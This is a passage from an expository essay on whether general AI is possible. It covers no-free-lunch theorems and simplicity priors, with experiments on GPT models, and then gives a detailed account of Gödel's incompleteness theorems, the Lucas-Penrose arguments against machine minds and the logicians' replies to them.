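With a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, that is about 2%. However, the examples have to be well spread. If the inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits and the label is the first digit, a learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. Also, no program can find the shortest description in every case, so real learners can only approximate the ideal learner.

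Simplicity helps less in search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) show in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that some searches beat others under a simplicity prior when there are enough options. But for any search, the expected number of tests needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options. One reason is that some problems are simple to describe but hard to search. For example, the right combination for a lock takes only a few digits to write down, but each wrong guess rules out only itself, so a thief has to try about half the combinations on average.

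This penalty is easy to exaggerate. For a search program 100 bits long, the constant in the proof is around 2<sup>−100</sup>. With a trillion options, the search would need at least a billionth of a billionth of a test, which is no restriction. Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating their result for this reason. The mathematics guarantees some gain from simplicity, but not a large one, and it leaves open how much better one search can be than another on the problems people have. It does show that a superintelligence would have no clever way to guess a truly random password and would have to steal it or find a way around it.

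### Do real learners prefer simple data?

Solomonoff's prior is an idealisation, so whether real networks and data tend towards simplicity is an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) examines both.

The researchers used an ordinary compression program to shrink a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the code needed to unpack it. The probability that uniformly random text would compress this much is below 10<sup>−1,292,913,987</sup>. When they shuffled the text, the same program could only shrink it to 837 megabytes, so much of the original saving came from the order of the text rather than from an inefficient way of storing it.

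Next, the researchers tested convolutional networks, which are designed for images and assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, on tables of data, including some for predicting flight delays and clicks on links. They turned each column into a pixel, although the order of the columns meant nothing. The networks still predicted well. The researchers calculated a guaranteed limit on the networks' errors from how far the trained networks could be compressed, and this limit accounted for most of their success. A preference for simple rules was apparently enough, even when the networks' assumptions about images were useless.

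They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. Larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller versions did.

GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text. To see whether untrained networks have it too, the researchers generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits from each of several trained and untrained versions of GPT-2, an older model. In this test, they measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition.

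| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random digits | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, base size | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that even the untrained models are biased towards simple sequences. With so many samples the difference is certainly real, but it is less than 0.4 on a scale of 100, and training produces a difference about a hundred times as large. Repetition is also a crude measure of simplicity. I therefore read the table mainly as evidence that networks acquire the bias from their data.

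These experiments also cannot show that most problems in nature are simple, because people collect datasets in which they expect to find patterns. But the evidence is relevant to the dispute about AGI, which is over the problems that people work on.

### Simplicity is also a bias

A defender of Chollet could answer that this only replaces one arbitrary assumption with another. Lattimore and Hutter concede that simplicity "still represents a bias towards certain problems", but they consider the bias universal because it favours no particular style of structured problem. Measured simplicity also depends on the programming language. A particular string of a million random digits would be simple in a language designed to print it with a one-letter command. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them, which can matter a great deal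 for a short string but hardly at all for a large dataset.

One can press the objection further by citing *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021), which says that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" under which one algorithm beats another as there are priors under which it loses. So for every prior that favours simple worlds, another favours worlds where preferring simplicity misleads people.

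Wolpert is right that mathematics alone cannot choose between priors. But we learn nothing about our world by counting priors unless we treat them all as equally credible, which repeats the theorems' original assumption, this time about priors. The objection also concerns whether we can justify a preference for simple explanations, and a machine can succeed without that justification. Aeroplanes fly even though nobody has solved Hume's problem of why the past is a guide to the future. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that general learning would be futile if the theorems' assumption described reality, and experience shows that it isn't.

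### Specialists and the human level

Chollet and LeCun are partly right. Every learner needs an inductive bias, and in a world without patterns even a superintelligence would predict no better than chance. So "general" must mean general over some range of tasks. People who call humans general usually mean the range of tasks humans can do, which makes the description true but not very informative.

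Specialists can also beat generalists when resources are limited. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on predicting protein structures because it was built for that one job. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a network on several tasks together makes it worse at some of them because the tasks compete for its capacity. They doubt that one AI that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

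This is a claim about trade-offs, and the evidence is mixed. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with another when the two share a common structure. Goldblum and colleagues describe a long trend away from specialisation, with one kind of network, the transformer, replacing specialised methods for images, language and tables. A program can also pick the right specialist for each problem, so a person doesn't have to. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a program chose among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-out examples, there would be a more than 99% probability that the error it measured for the winner was within 3.4 percentage points of the true figure, provided that future cases resemble the examples.

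Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a combined system could match the specialists if it developed specialised parts internally, for instance by sending different questions to different parts of the network. Whether such a system is one general intelligence or a thousand specialists makes little difference to the people who use it or compete with it. If each specialist is better than people at its own task, the combined system outperforms people at all of those tasks.

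The theorems do not refer to humans, so they do not set a ceiling at the human level. A reader who commented on Hoel's essay accepted that there may be a boundary beyond which improving one ability must worsen another, but pointed out that humans could be far from it. The reader added that machines move very fast by human standards even though nothing can travel faster than light. We would have to study hardware, data and training methods to find out where the boundary lies. In chess it is evidently well above us. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player of all time.

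## What did Gödel prove, and how do Lucas and Penrose use it against machine minds?

Some philosophers think Gödel's incompleteness theorems put people permanently ahead of machines, which the no-free-lunch theorems cannot do because they treat both alike. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms covering basic arithmetic leaves some statements of arithmetic unsettled. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) argued that for any machine, a person can see the truth of a statement that the machine cannot prove, and that minds are therefore not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both men rely on a difference between what a system can prove and what a person can see, so the exact wording of the theorems matters.

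### The first incompleteness theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which is about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms describe counting up by one, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all whole numbers have it.

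The first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions:

- F is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A machine can list the axioms of F. There may be infinitely many of them, as there are in PA.
- F includes enough arithmetic. A few basic axioms for addition and multiplication will do, and a system about something else, such as sets, qualifies if it can prove translations of those axioms.

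If F meets all three conditions, its language contains a statement that F can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's original proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

The theorem needs every one of these conditions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it leaves nothing unsettled. If we took all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms, the system would be consistent and would settle every statement of arithmetic, but no machine could list its axioms. Some useful theories also contain too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the examples of elementary Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of addition without multiplication. In each of these theories, a mechanical procedure can settle every statement.

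Gödel's theorem is about proof within a particular formal system. If a system F cannot prove some statement, another system can, if only by taking that statement as an axiom. The theorem is often misread as showing that there are truths nobody can ever prove.

### How Gödel built his sentence

Gödel proved that unsettled statements exist by showing how to construct one from a description of the system. This statement is now called the Gödel sentence, or G.

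For PA, the recipe starts by giving every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits. Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA can express "m is the code of a proof of the formula with code n" as a statement about the numbers m and n. For any two particular numbers, PA can prove this statement if it is true and refute it if it is false.

The sentence also has to refer to itself. It cannot simply contain its own code number written out in full, because the number would be longer than the sentence. Gödel's way round this was to describe the number instead. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable. Now consider the formula

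no number is the code of a proof of the sentence with code d(x),

and let k be the code of this formula. Putting k in place of x gives the sentence G:

no number is the code of a proof of the sentence with code d(k).

By definition, d(k) is the code of the sentence we get by putting k into the formula with code k, and that sentence is G. So G is true if and only if PA does not prove G, and PA can prove this equivalence. G is still a statement about whole numbers, although an enormously long one. Like Goldbach's conjecture, it is the claim that no number has a certain property, and a calculation can check whether any particular number has it.

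Suppose PA proved G. The proof would have a code number, and PA could verify by calculation that this number is the code of a proof of G. PA would then have proved that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. PA cannot refute G either, unless it wrongly proves that a number with some checkable property exists when none does. Rosser's version uses a slightly different sentence to avoid this exception.

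### The second incompleteness theorem

The argument just given establishes a conditional: if PA is consistent, then G. But it is elementary reasoning about codes and calculations, which PA can carry out too. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, describes this step as essential to the proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Let Con(PA) be the arithmetical statement that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Then

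PA proves: if Con(PA), then G.

If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The second incompleteness theorem extends this result to every system that meets the three conditions and contains a little more arithmetic, including a limited form of induction. The formula for consistency must also express it in a natural way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can define "proof" so artificially that a system does prove its own "consistency".

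| Statement | Does PA prove it, if everything PA proves is true? |
|---|---|
| If PA is consistent, then G | yes |
| If G, then PA is consistent | yes |
| PA is consistent | no |
| G | no |

Someone who follows Gödel's proof and concludes that G is true has therefore used a conditional that PA also proves, and goes beyond PA only by accepting that PA is consistent.

Adding Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom does not remove the incompleteness. The enlarged system, PA+, proves G from the new axiom and the conditional, but a machine can list the axioms of PA+ too, so PA+ has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove if it is consistent. Adding Con(PA+) gives a third system with another unprovable sentence, and so on. Even if a program added the whole infinite series of axioms at once, a machine could still list the axioms of the resulting system, so the theorem would apply again.

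### Lucas's argument

Lucas uses the first theorem against mechanism, the view that a mind is a machine. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system".
2. A machine that adequately models a human mind is consistent and can do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the formal system of such a machine has a Gödel sentence that the system cannot prove, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
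4. A human mind can see that the sentence is true.
5. So for every such machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
6. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

Gödel's theorem is only part of this argument. The argument also relies on the bridge premises that machines are formal systems, that a model of the mind must be consistent, and that people can see that the Gödel sentence is true.

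Lucas argues that any machine can be described as a formal system because it has a finite number of parts, and so only a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. With enough time and paper, somebody could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, then record whatever the machine did as a proof. In his view this also holds for a machine with a random component, as long as the component selects only among permitted moves. For example, it may select which theorem of Euclid the machine proves next, but it may not let the machine "prove" a false one.

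Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist goes first and presents a definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas answers with that machine's Gödel sentence. The mechanist may then improve the machine, perhaps by adding the sentence as an axiom, but the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence, so the mind can always answer again. In a later essay, *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) stresses that he is offering a schema of refutation, which he adapts to each machine in turn, and does not claim to have a single conclusive proof against all of them.

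Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can outdo only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas agrees but thinks the objection is irrelevant, because he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. He argues that if his mind is a machine, it must be a particular one, and that whichever machine the mechanist names, Lucas can do something it cannot.

### Lucas's replies

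Constructing a Gödel sentence is mechanical, so a mechanist might build a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences as axioms. Lucas answers that this machine also follows definite rules, so it has a further Gödel sentence that it never proves. This exchange can continue past any infinite series of additions, and mathematicians number the later stages with transfinite ordinals, which extend the count past the whole numbers. No algorithm can name all these ordinals. Lucas is confident that people can always invent new names by ingenuity, without a rule, though a critic could say that people cannot be sure of naming them all either.

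The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a different machine, which would adopt unproved statements on trial and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas replies that it might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence and never discover the mistake. For instance, adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA gives a system that is consistent if PA is, but not sound, because the new axiom is false. Lucas thinks that if the machine had better rules for choosing its axioms, he could construct a Gödel sentence for the system those rules define.

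Hilary Putnam objected that nobody can know a machine's Gödel sentence to be true without knowing that the machine is consistent. In reply, Lucas first asks the mechanist whether the proposed machine is consistent. If the mechanist cannot vouch for this, Lucas rejects the machine as a model of the mind, since an inconsistent system would prove even that 2 and 2 make 5. If the mechanist does vouch for it, Lucas infers that the Gödel sentence is true and rejects the machine because it cannot prove that sentence.

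In a shorter version, he asks the mechanist only whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent. If the mechanist says no, the machine must be consistent, because an inconsistent machine could prove everything, and so its Gödel sentence is true. In both versions, the mechanist supplies the missing knowledge about the machine.

People also contradict themselves, but Lucas regards these contradictions as mistakes, not policy. When people notice a contradiction, they usually give up one side of it, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both. He also thinks it reasonable for people to assert their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof of a system's consistency within that system, but not informal arguments or proofs from outside it. Lucas gives the example of Gerhard Gentzen, who proved PA consistent by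 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. Lucas grants that such a proof is only as reliable as the wider principles it uses.

A formal description of a whole mind would presumably be so long that no one person could work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas replies that he could get help from all the world's mathematicians and from computers.

### Penrose's argument of 1989

Penrose's original argument was relatively similar to Lucas's, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, but it used a theorem of Turing's that is closely related to Gödel's. Penrose was also less interested in individual minds than in the methods of proof that mathematicians share.

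Suppose that mathematicians establish what is true by following an algorithm F, and that they know what F is and can see that it is sound. A sound system proves only true statements, so it cannot contradict itself. The mathematicians can therefore see that F is consistent and that its Gödel sentence is true. But F cannot prove that sentence, so F does not contain all of their methods, contrary to the assumption. In a reply to nine commentators, Penrose (1996) concluded that mathematicians are not using "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. He was struck that none of the nine had disputed this conclusion.

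They could accept it because the word "knowably" leaves three possibilities open. Mathematicians may follow an algorithm that nobody could ever know, they may follow one that they could know but not recognise as sound, or their reasoning may be unsound. Penrose admits that these are logically possible but finds none of them plausible.

Penrose argues that mathematicians do not follow an unknowable algorithm, because they can break each step of a proof down into something obvious. He also doubts that evolution could have produced such an algorithm, since it would have to settle mathematical questions beyond the reach of standard set theory, which our remote ancestors never needed to answer. A general ability to understand things would have been useful to them, and he thinks natural selection favoured this ability, which he believes is not a computation.

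Engineers might instead produce the algorithm by training or artificial evolution, without being able to understand it. Penrose responds that they would still know the procedures they used to create it. He argues that they could construct the corresponding formal system from those procedures, and that Gödel's theorem would then apply.

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make many mistakes, but says they can correct them. He is concerned with what people can in principle see to be true, given enough time and care. He thinks it would be dangerous for any scientist to hold that mathematical reasoning is fundamentally unsound, because nearly all of detailed science depends on it.

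### Penrose's argument of 1994

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a further argument that does not require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound. Penrose considered it the book's central new argument and was surprised that almost all his critics had ignored it. The exception was the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), he called it much more interesting than the earlier arguments and free of their obvious flaws, but he rejected its assumption that we can know ourselves to be sound.

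In this argument, a mathematician uses "I am F" as shorthand for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use". The mathematician supposes that this is true and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F together with the extra assumption "I am F". On the present supposition that assumption is true, so F′ is sound as well.
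4. So the Gödel sentence of F′, written G(F′), is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. Since F captures all my methods, F can prove this conditional too. F′ also has "I am F" as an assumption, so F′ can prove G(F′).
6. F′ both can and cannot prove G(F′), which is impossible. So I am not F.

The same reasoning applies to any other formal system, however complicated, because the system's soundness follows from the soundness of the mathematician's own methods. F′ is essential to the argument because F alone would not produce a contradiction. The mathematician could also infer the Gödel sentence of F from "I am F", but F need not include the assumption "I am F".

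Chalmers and Penrose disagree about how much this argument would prove even if it worked. Chalmers thinks it uses the stronger supposition "I know that I am F", so it would show only that nobody could know which system they are. He considers that threatening enough, since it would mean that scientists could never discover the formal system behind human reasoning. Penrose insists that he needs only "I am F". He concludes that people are not any system they could know, whether or not they ever came to believe they were that system.

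Penrose restricts the argument to claims that a particular computation never halts, a class that includes Gödel sentences. He does this to guard against the paradox of "This sentence is false", which the argument may resemble, especially because the mathematician asserts the soundness of the methods they are using. He compares the restriction to the precautions in set theory, where mathematicians can reason safely about sets of sets but run into contradictions if they allow a set of all sets.

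### What they conclude about AI

If Lucas is right, nobody can build "strong artificial intelligence", the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human. Lucas still expects that people will be able to build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, but he thinks no single machine could simulate every piece. He accepts that machines may outdo human minds in nearly all respects. His argument is compatible with a system that surpasses people at everything except recognising the truth of its own Gödel sentence. He even allows that somebody might create a mind out of "valves and relays", but he would no longer count it as a machine, because its behaviour would not follow from the workings of its parts.

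Penrose draws the more restrictive conclusion that computation cannot even simulate the outward behaviour of someone who understands mathematics, so sensitive enough questioning would usually reveal that a computer was a computer. He is arguing against optimists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who holds that robots could come to exceed all human mental abilities. If Penrose is right, no purely computational robot could match human mathematicians, let alone surpass them.

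Penrose's quantum theory of consciousness goes beyond his argument from Gödel. He reasons that mathematicians are physical objects, so if no computation can simulate what they do, some physical process in their brains must be noncomputable. He expects to find this process in a future theory that unites quantum physics with the classical physics of large objects, but admits that nobody has discovered that theory yet. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. When critics attacked the proposal, Penrose defended the logic and the physics, and Hameroff defended the biology.

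A reader can accept the argument from Gödel and still reject Penrose's quantum theory of the brain. Lucas regards the mind and the puzzles of quantum physics as separate problems. Penrose says he has strong reasons for his physical proposals apart from Gödel's theorem. Even if the brain uses noncomputable physics, this may not explain consciousness. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to conscious experience any more than computations should.

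## Does the Gödelian argument against machine minds succeed?

Most mathematical logicians reject the argument, but for different reasons. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, describes two main criticisms. Some critics say that people could be consistent machines without being able to tell that they are, and others say that people could be inconsistent machines. Krajewski argues that Lucas is wrong whether people are consistent or not, so a supporter could not defend him by complaining that these critics contradict each other.

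### Seeing that the Gödel sentence is true

Putnam's objection applies to both Lucas's argument and Penrose's 1989 argument. He first made it in 1960, against a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. People can prove only that a machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person would have to know that the machine is consistent.

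Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. The example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, a long enough calculation would show this, so Peano arithmetic could refute the new axiom. If it is true, all the axioms of the enlarged system are true. The system is therefore consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and proving the system consistent would settle a question for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars.

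Lucas and Penrose might reply that they mean what people can do in principle, given unlimited time. Koellner answers that people would then have to be able to tell, for every formal system, whether it is consistent. No machine can do that, so assuming that people can do it assumes the conclusion. If a person instead asserts the Gödel sentence of every machine, without first excluding the inconsistent ones, some of those sentences will be false. Krajewski argues more generally that every argument in Lucas's style leads to either a vicious circle or a contradiction.

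Nagel and Newman replied that Putnam was being dogmatic in assuming that the machine could construct any consistency proof that a person could. But his objection requires only that nobody has ruled this out, because Nagel and Newman were the ones claiming that Gödel's theorem sets minds apart from machines.

Lucas replies that the mechanist must vouch for the machine's consistency. An honest mechanist might say, "I think it is consistent, but I can't prove it." The machine could still be a perfect model of the mind, and Lucas's only evidence that it is consistent would be the mechanist's opinion.

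Even if the mechanist truthfully tells Lucas that a machine is consistent, adding the machine's Gödel sentence as an axiom can make it inconsistent. Suppose the machine is Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is this machine, and its Gödel sentence is true. But that sentence implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so adding it contradicts the false axiom. Lucas therefore has to ask about consistency again each time the mechanist improves a machine by adding its Gödel sentence.

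Penrose overlooked this case when he wrote in *Shadows of the Mind* that adding its Gödel sentence to a consistent system always gives another consistent system. The logician Solomon Feferman used the example to correct him in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*. He also found that Penrose had confused consistency with a stronger condition called ω-consistency. A system lacks ω-consistency if it proves that some number has a property but also refutes this for each particular number. The machine with the false axiom does this, since it proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction but can also prove, for each particular number, that it does not. Penrose (1996) accepted the corrections and changed later printings of the book. Feferman did not think the errors alone undermined Penrose's case, which he doubted for other reasons.

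Penrose had a better answer to Putnam than Lucas did. He argued that people could check the machine piece by piece, because each of its axioms and rules would have to be something they already found obvious. Chalmers replies that a program that simulates a brain isn't divided into axioms and rules. It takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can always construct a system of axioms and rules with the same output, but one of those "rules" might be as complicated as a whole neural network, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it never leads from a truth to a falsehood.

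### A machine that cannot identify itself

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas holds that if his mind is a machine, it must be a particular machine, and that he can show it isn't whichever one the mechanist names. But something can be particular without anyone being able to name it. For example, somebody was the first person to eat an oyster, but nobody will ever know who. And even if the mechanist named the right machine by luck, Lucas would still have to find out that it was consistent.

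Penrose finds the idea of an unknowable algorithm especially odd in AI because, he says, there would be no point in trying to do AI if nobody could know the procedures. But engineers can know the procedure that produced a system without knowing what the system will output. The instructions for training a neural network can be short, and someone who has read them may still not know whether the trained network ever outputs a false statement about arithmetic.

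Neuroscientists might one day discover, by examining brains, which formal system captures human reasoning. Chalmers argues that even this would not lead to a contradiction, because their observations would come from outside the system, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent people from using outside evidence to learn that their own system is consistent. There would be a contradiction only if people could learn both which system captures their reasoning and that it is consistent using the system's own resources, and he sees no reason to think that anyone could identify their own program by introspection.

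### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind, even in pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle, or both. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

The proof assumes that everything an ideal mathematician could ever prove, given unlimited time and no lapses of attention, is true. If some machine produces exactly the same statements, its system is sound, so by Gödel's theorem there is a true statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute. The ideal mathematician proves the same things as the machine, and so cannot settle that statement either. So if the first half of the disjunction is false, the second half is true. Both halves could also be true.

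The unsolvable problems in the second half can be as ordinary as whether a particular equation has a solution in whole numbers.

Gödel saw that the theorem does not rule out a machine equivalent to the ideal mathematician. If such a machine exists, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is true. He added that they might mistake this inability to understand themselves for a sign that their minds have no limits. Twenty years later he told the philosopher Hao Wang that people might even discover such a machine empirically, though they could not prove that it was equivalent to mathematical intuition.

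Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved either. He hoped that a proof of the first would follow once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

He also thought each half of the disjunction counts against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it must be more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If some problems are unsolvable, mathematics cannot be a human invention, because creators know all the properties of what they create. The second inference looks weak, since whoever invented chess presumably did not know whether White can force a win.

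### What follows from generous assumptions

The disjunction is about an ideal mind, and philosophers don't agree on how ideal it should be. Koellner deals with this by working in a formal system called EAT, which combines Peano arithmetic and the standard principles of truth with four assumptions about the ideal mind:

- It knows every truth of pure logic.
- If it knows A, and knows that A implies C, it knows C.
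- It knows only truths.
- If it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

These assumptions are very generous, since most truths of pure logic are so long that writing one down would take more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants them anyway, because the more powerful the ideal mind is, the easier it should be to show that it surpasses every machine.

The logician William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction within EAT, so in this setting Gödel was right to call it established. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also settled the status of three claims that people often confuse.

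| Claim about the ideal mind | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the mathematics that the ideal mind can know | yes (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mind knows that some such machine exists | yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mind knows to be the one | no (Reinhardt) |

An ideal mind could know that it is a machine without knowing which machine it is, just as someone who buys a raffle ticket knows that some ticket will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism overlooked this distinction. They had shown only that an ideal mind could not know which machine it is.

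So nobody can prove from these assumptions alone that the mind surpasses every machine. Lucas would need a further assumption, and Koellner finds it hard to see what that might be. But the results show only that the assumptions are consistent with the mind being a machine, not that it is one.

Koellner is sceptical of the whole framework. He compares the debate to entering Kafka's castle, where one first accepts an implausible scenario and everything then proceeds rationally. The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes with approval, made a similar complaint about Gödel's lecture. He wrote that it is not obvious what it would even mean for a human mind to be a Turing machine.

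### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's disjunction assumes a mind that proves only truths, but real people make mistakes. The incompleteness theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems, so it does not limit a machine that sometimes contradicts itself. Penrose attributes this reply to Turing. Such a machine could assert its own Gödel sentence, and perhaps everything else that human mathematicians assert, as long as it was sometimes wrong.

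Lucas replies that an inconsistent machine would prove every statement. This is true only of a machine that accepts every logical consequence of everything it has asserted. A machine that withdrew a claim when it noticed a contradiction, as people do, need not prove every statement.

Penrose regards such mistakes as correctable. One commentator on his book had mentioned Alfred Kempe's "proof" of the four-colour theorem, which contained a mistake that went unnoticed for some time. Mathematicians eventually found it, and a correct proof later used some of Kempe's ideas. Penrose asks how people could recognise such errors if they were only computers, since he thinks the standard they use to judge them is not computable.

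He also argues that mechanism cannot be defended by appealing to a computer's errors, because engineers could add safeguards. Only a finite set of the machine's assertions matters to his argument, and he thinks it would take a "conspiracy" for every computational method of removing the errors from that set to fail. A critic can answer that engineers could fail without a conspiracy. For any finite set of statements, some program removes exactly the false ones, since it could contain a list of them, but knowing that such a program exists is not enough to identify it.

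Chalmers prefers not to rely on errors, because he thinks doing so would concede too much to Penrose. If the argument failed only because people make errors, no sound machine could match human ability in arithmetic, and people would owe their insight into Gödel sentences to being unsound, which he finds hard to believe. Still, errors are enough to stop Lucas's proof from applying to actual people and to actual AI systems, which make plenty of mathematical mistakes.

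### Knowing that one is sound

In his 1994 argument, Penrose blames the contradiction on the mathematician's supposition "I am F". Chalmers traces it instead to the assumption that people can know beyond doubt that they are sound, which he shows leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not people are machines.

Consider any reasoner who can do basic arithmetic. Suppose that when the reasoner establishes something, they can also establish that they believe it. Suppose they know that they draw simple logical inferences, and that whenever they believe something they also believe that they believe it. Finally, suppose they are certain that they believe no contradiction. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that is true if and only if the reasoner does not believe G. The reasoner can now argue as follows:

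1. If I believed G, I would believe that I believe it. But I would also believe that I do not believe it, because that is what G amounts to. So I would believe a contradiction.
2. I am certain that I believe no contradiction, so I do not believe G.
3. That is just what G claims, so G is true.

The reasoner has established G and therefore believes it, so by the first step the reasoner believes a contradiction. Chalmers adapted this proof from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, at the suggestion of Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's commentators. The proof does not depend on the reasoner being a computer, so denying that the reasoner is one does not remove the contradiction. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

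Penrose relies here on his restriction to claims about whether particular computations run forever. He imagines an oracle that gives correct verdicts on such claims and says nothing else. It can privately believe that all its verdicts are correct. The sentence G poses no problem for the oracle, which never has to give a verdict on G because G is not about whether a computation runs forever.

The oracle shows that self-trust can be harmless. But the mathematician in Penrose's argument also reasons about truth, knowledge and "I am F", and it is much less clear that these steps are safe. To check them, logicians need a theory in which truth and provability can apply to statements about truth and provability. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, uses such a theory, called DTK. He shows that Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, that neither half of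 it can be proved or refuted there, and that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. Making the ideal mind more powerful does not help, and he gives reasons to doubt that any plausible change to the theory of truth would.

Other logicians have tried to rescue parts of the argument. Koellner objected that two of its steps apply rules to statements that DTK does not treat as definitely true or false. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* argues that both steps become legitimate if the statements are read as being only about arithmetic, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. It also constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only because of a feature it calls pathological. Gödel hoped that solving the paradoxes would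 lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Logicians now have several theories of truth that avoid the paradoxes, but so far none has led to such a proof.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A recent theorem uses Gödel's construction for a more modest purpose. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, do not claim that people surpass every machine. They prove that no AI system can have all of the following properties:

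- It is accurate: it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know".
- It is trusted: some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It is human-level: whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that, when asked whether a program will stop, always answers "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know". As in the halting proof, a program g runs A on g's own text, loops forever if A answers "stops", and otherwise stops at once. If A is accurate, it cannot answer "stops", because g would then loop forever. So g stops, which means A cannot answer "runs forever" either and must answer "don't know". But people who trust A can conclude by this reasoning that g stops.

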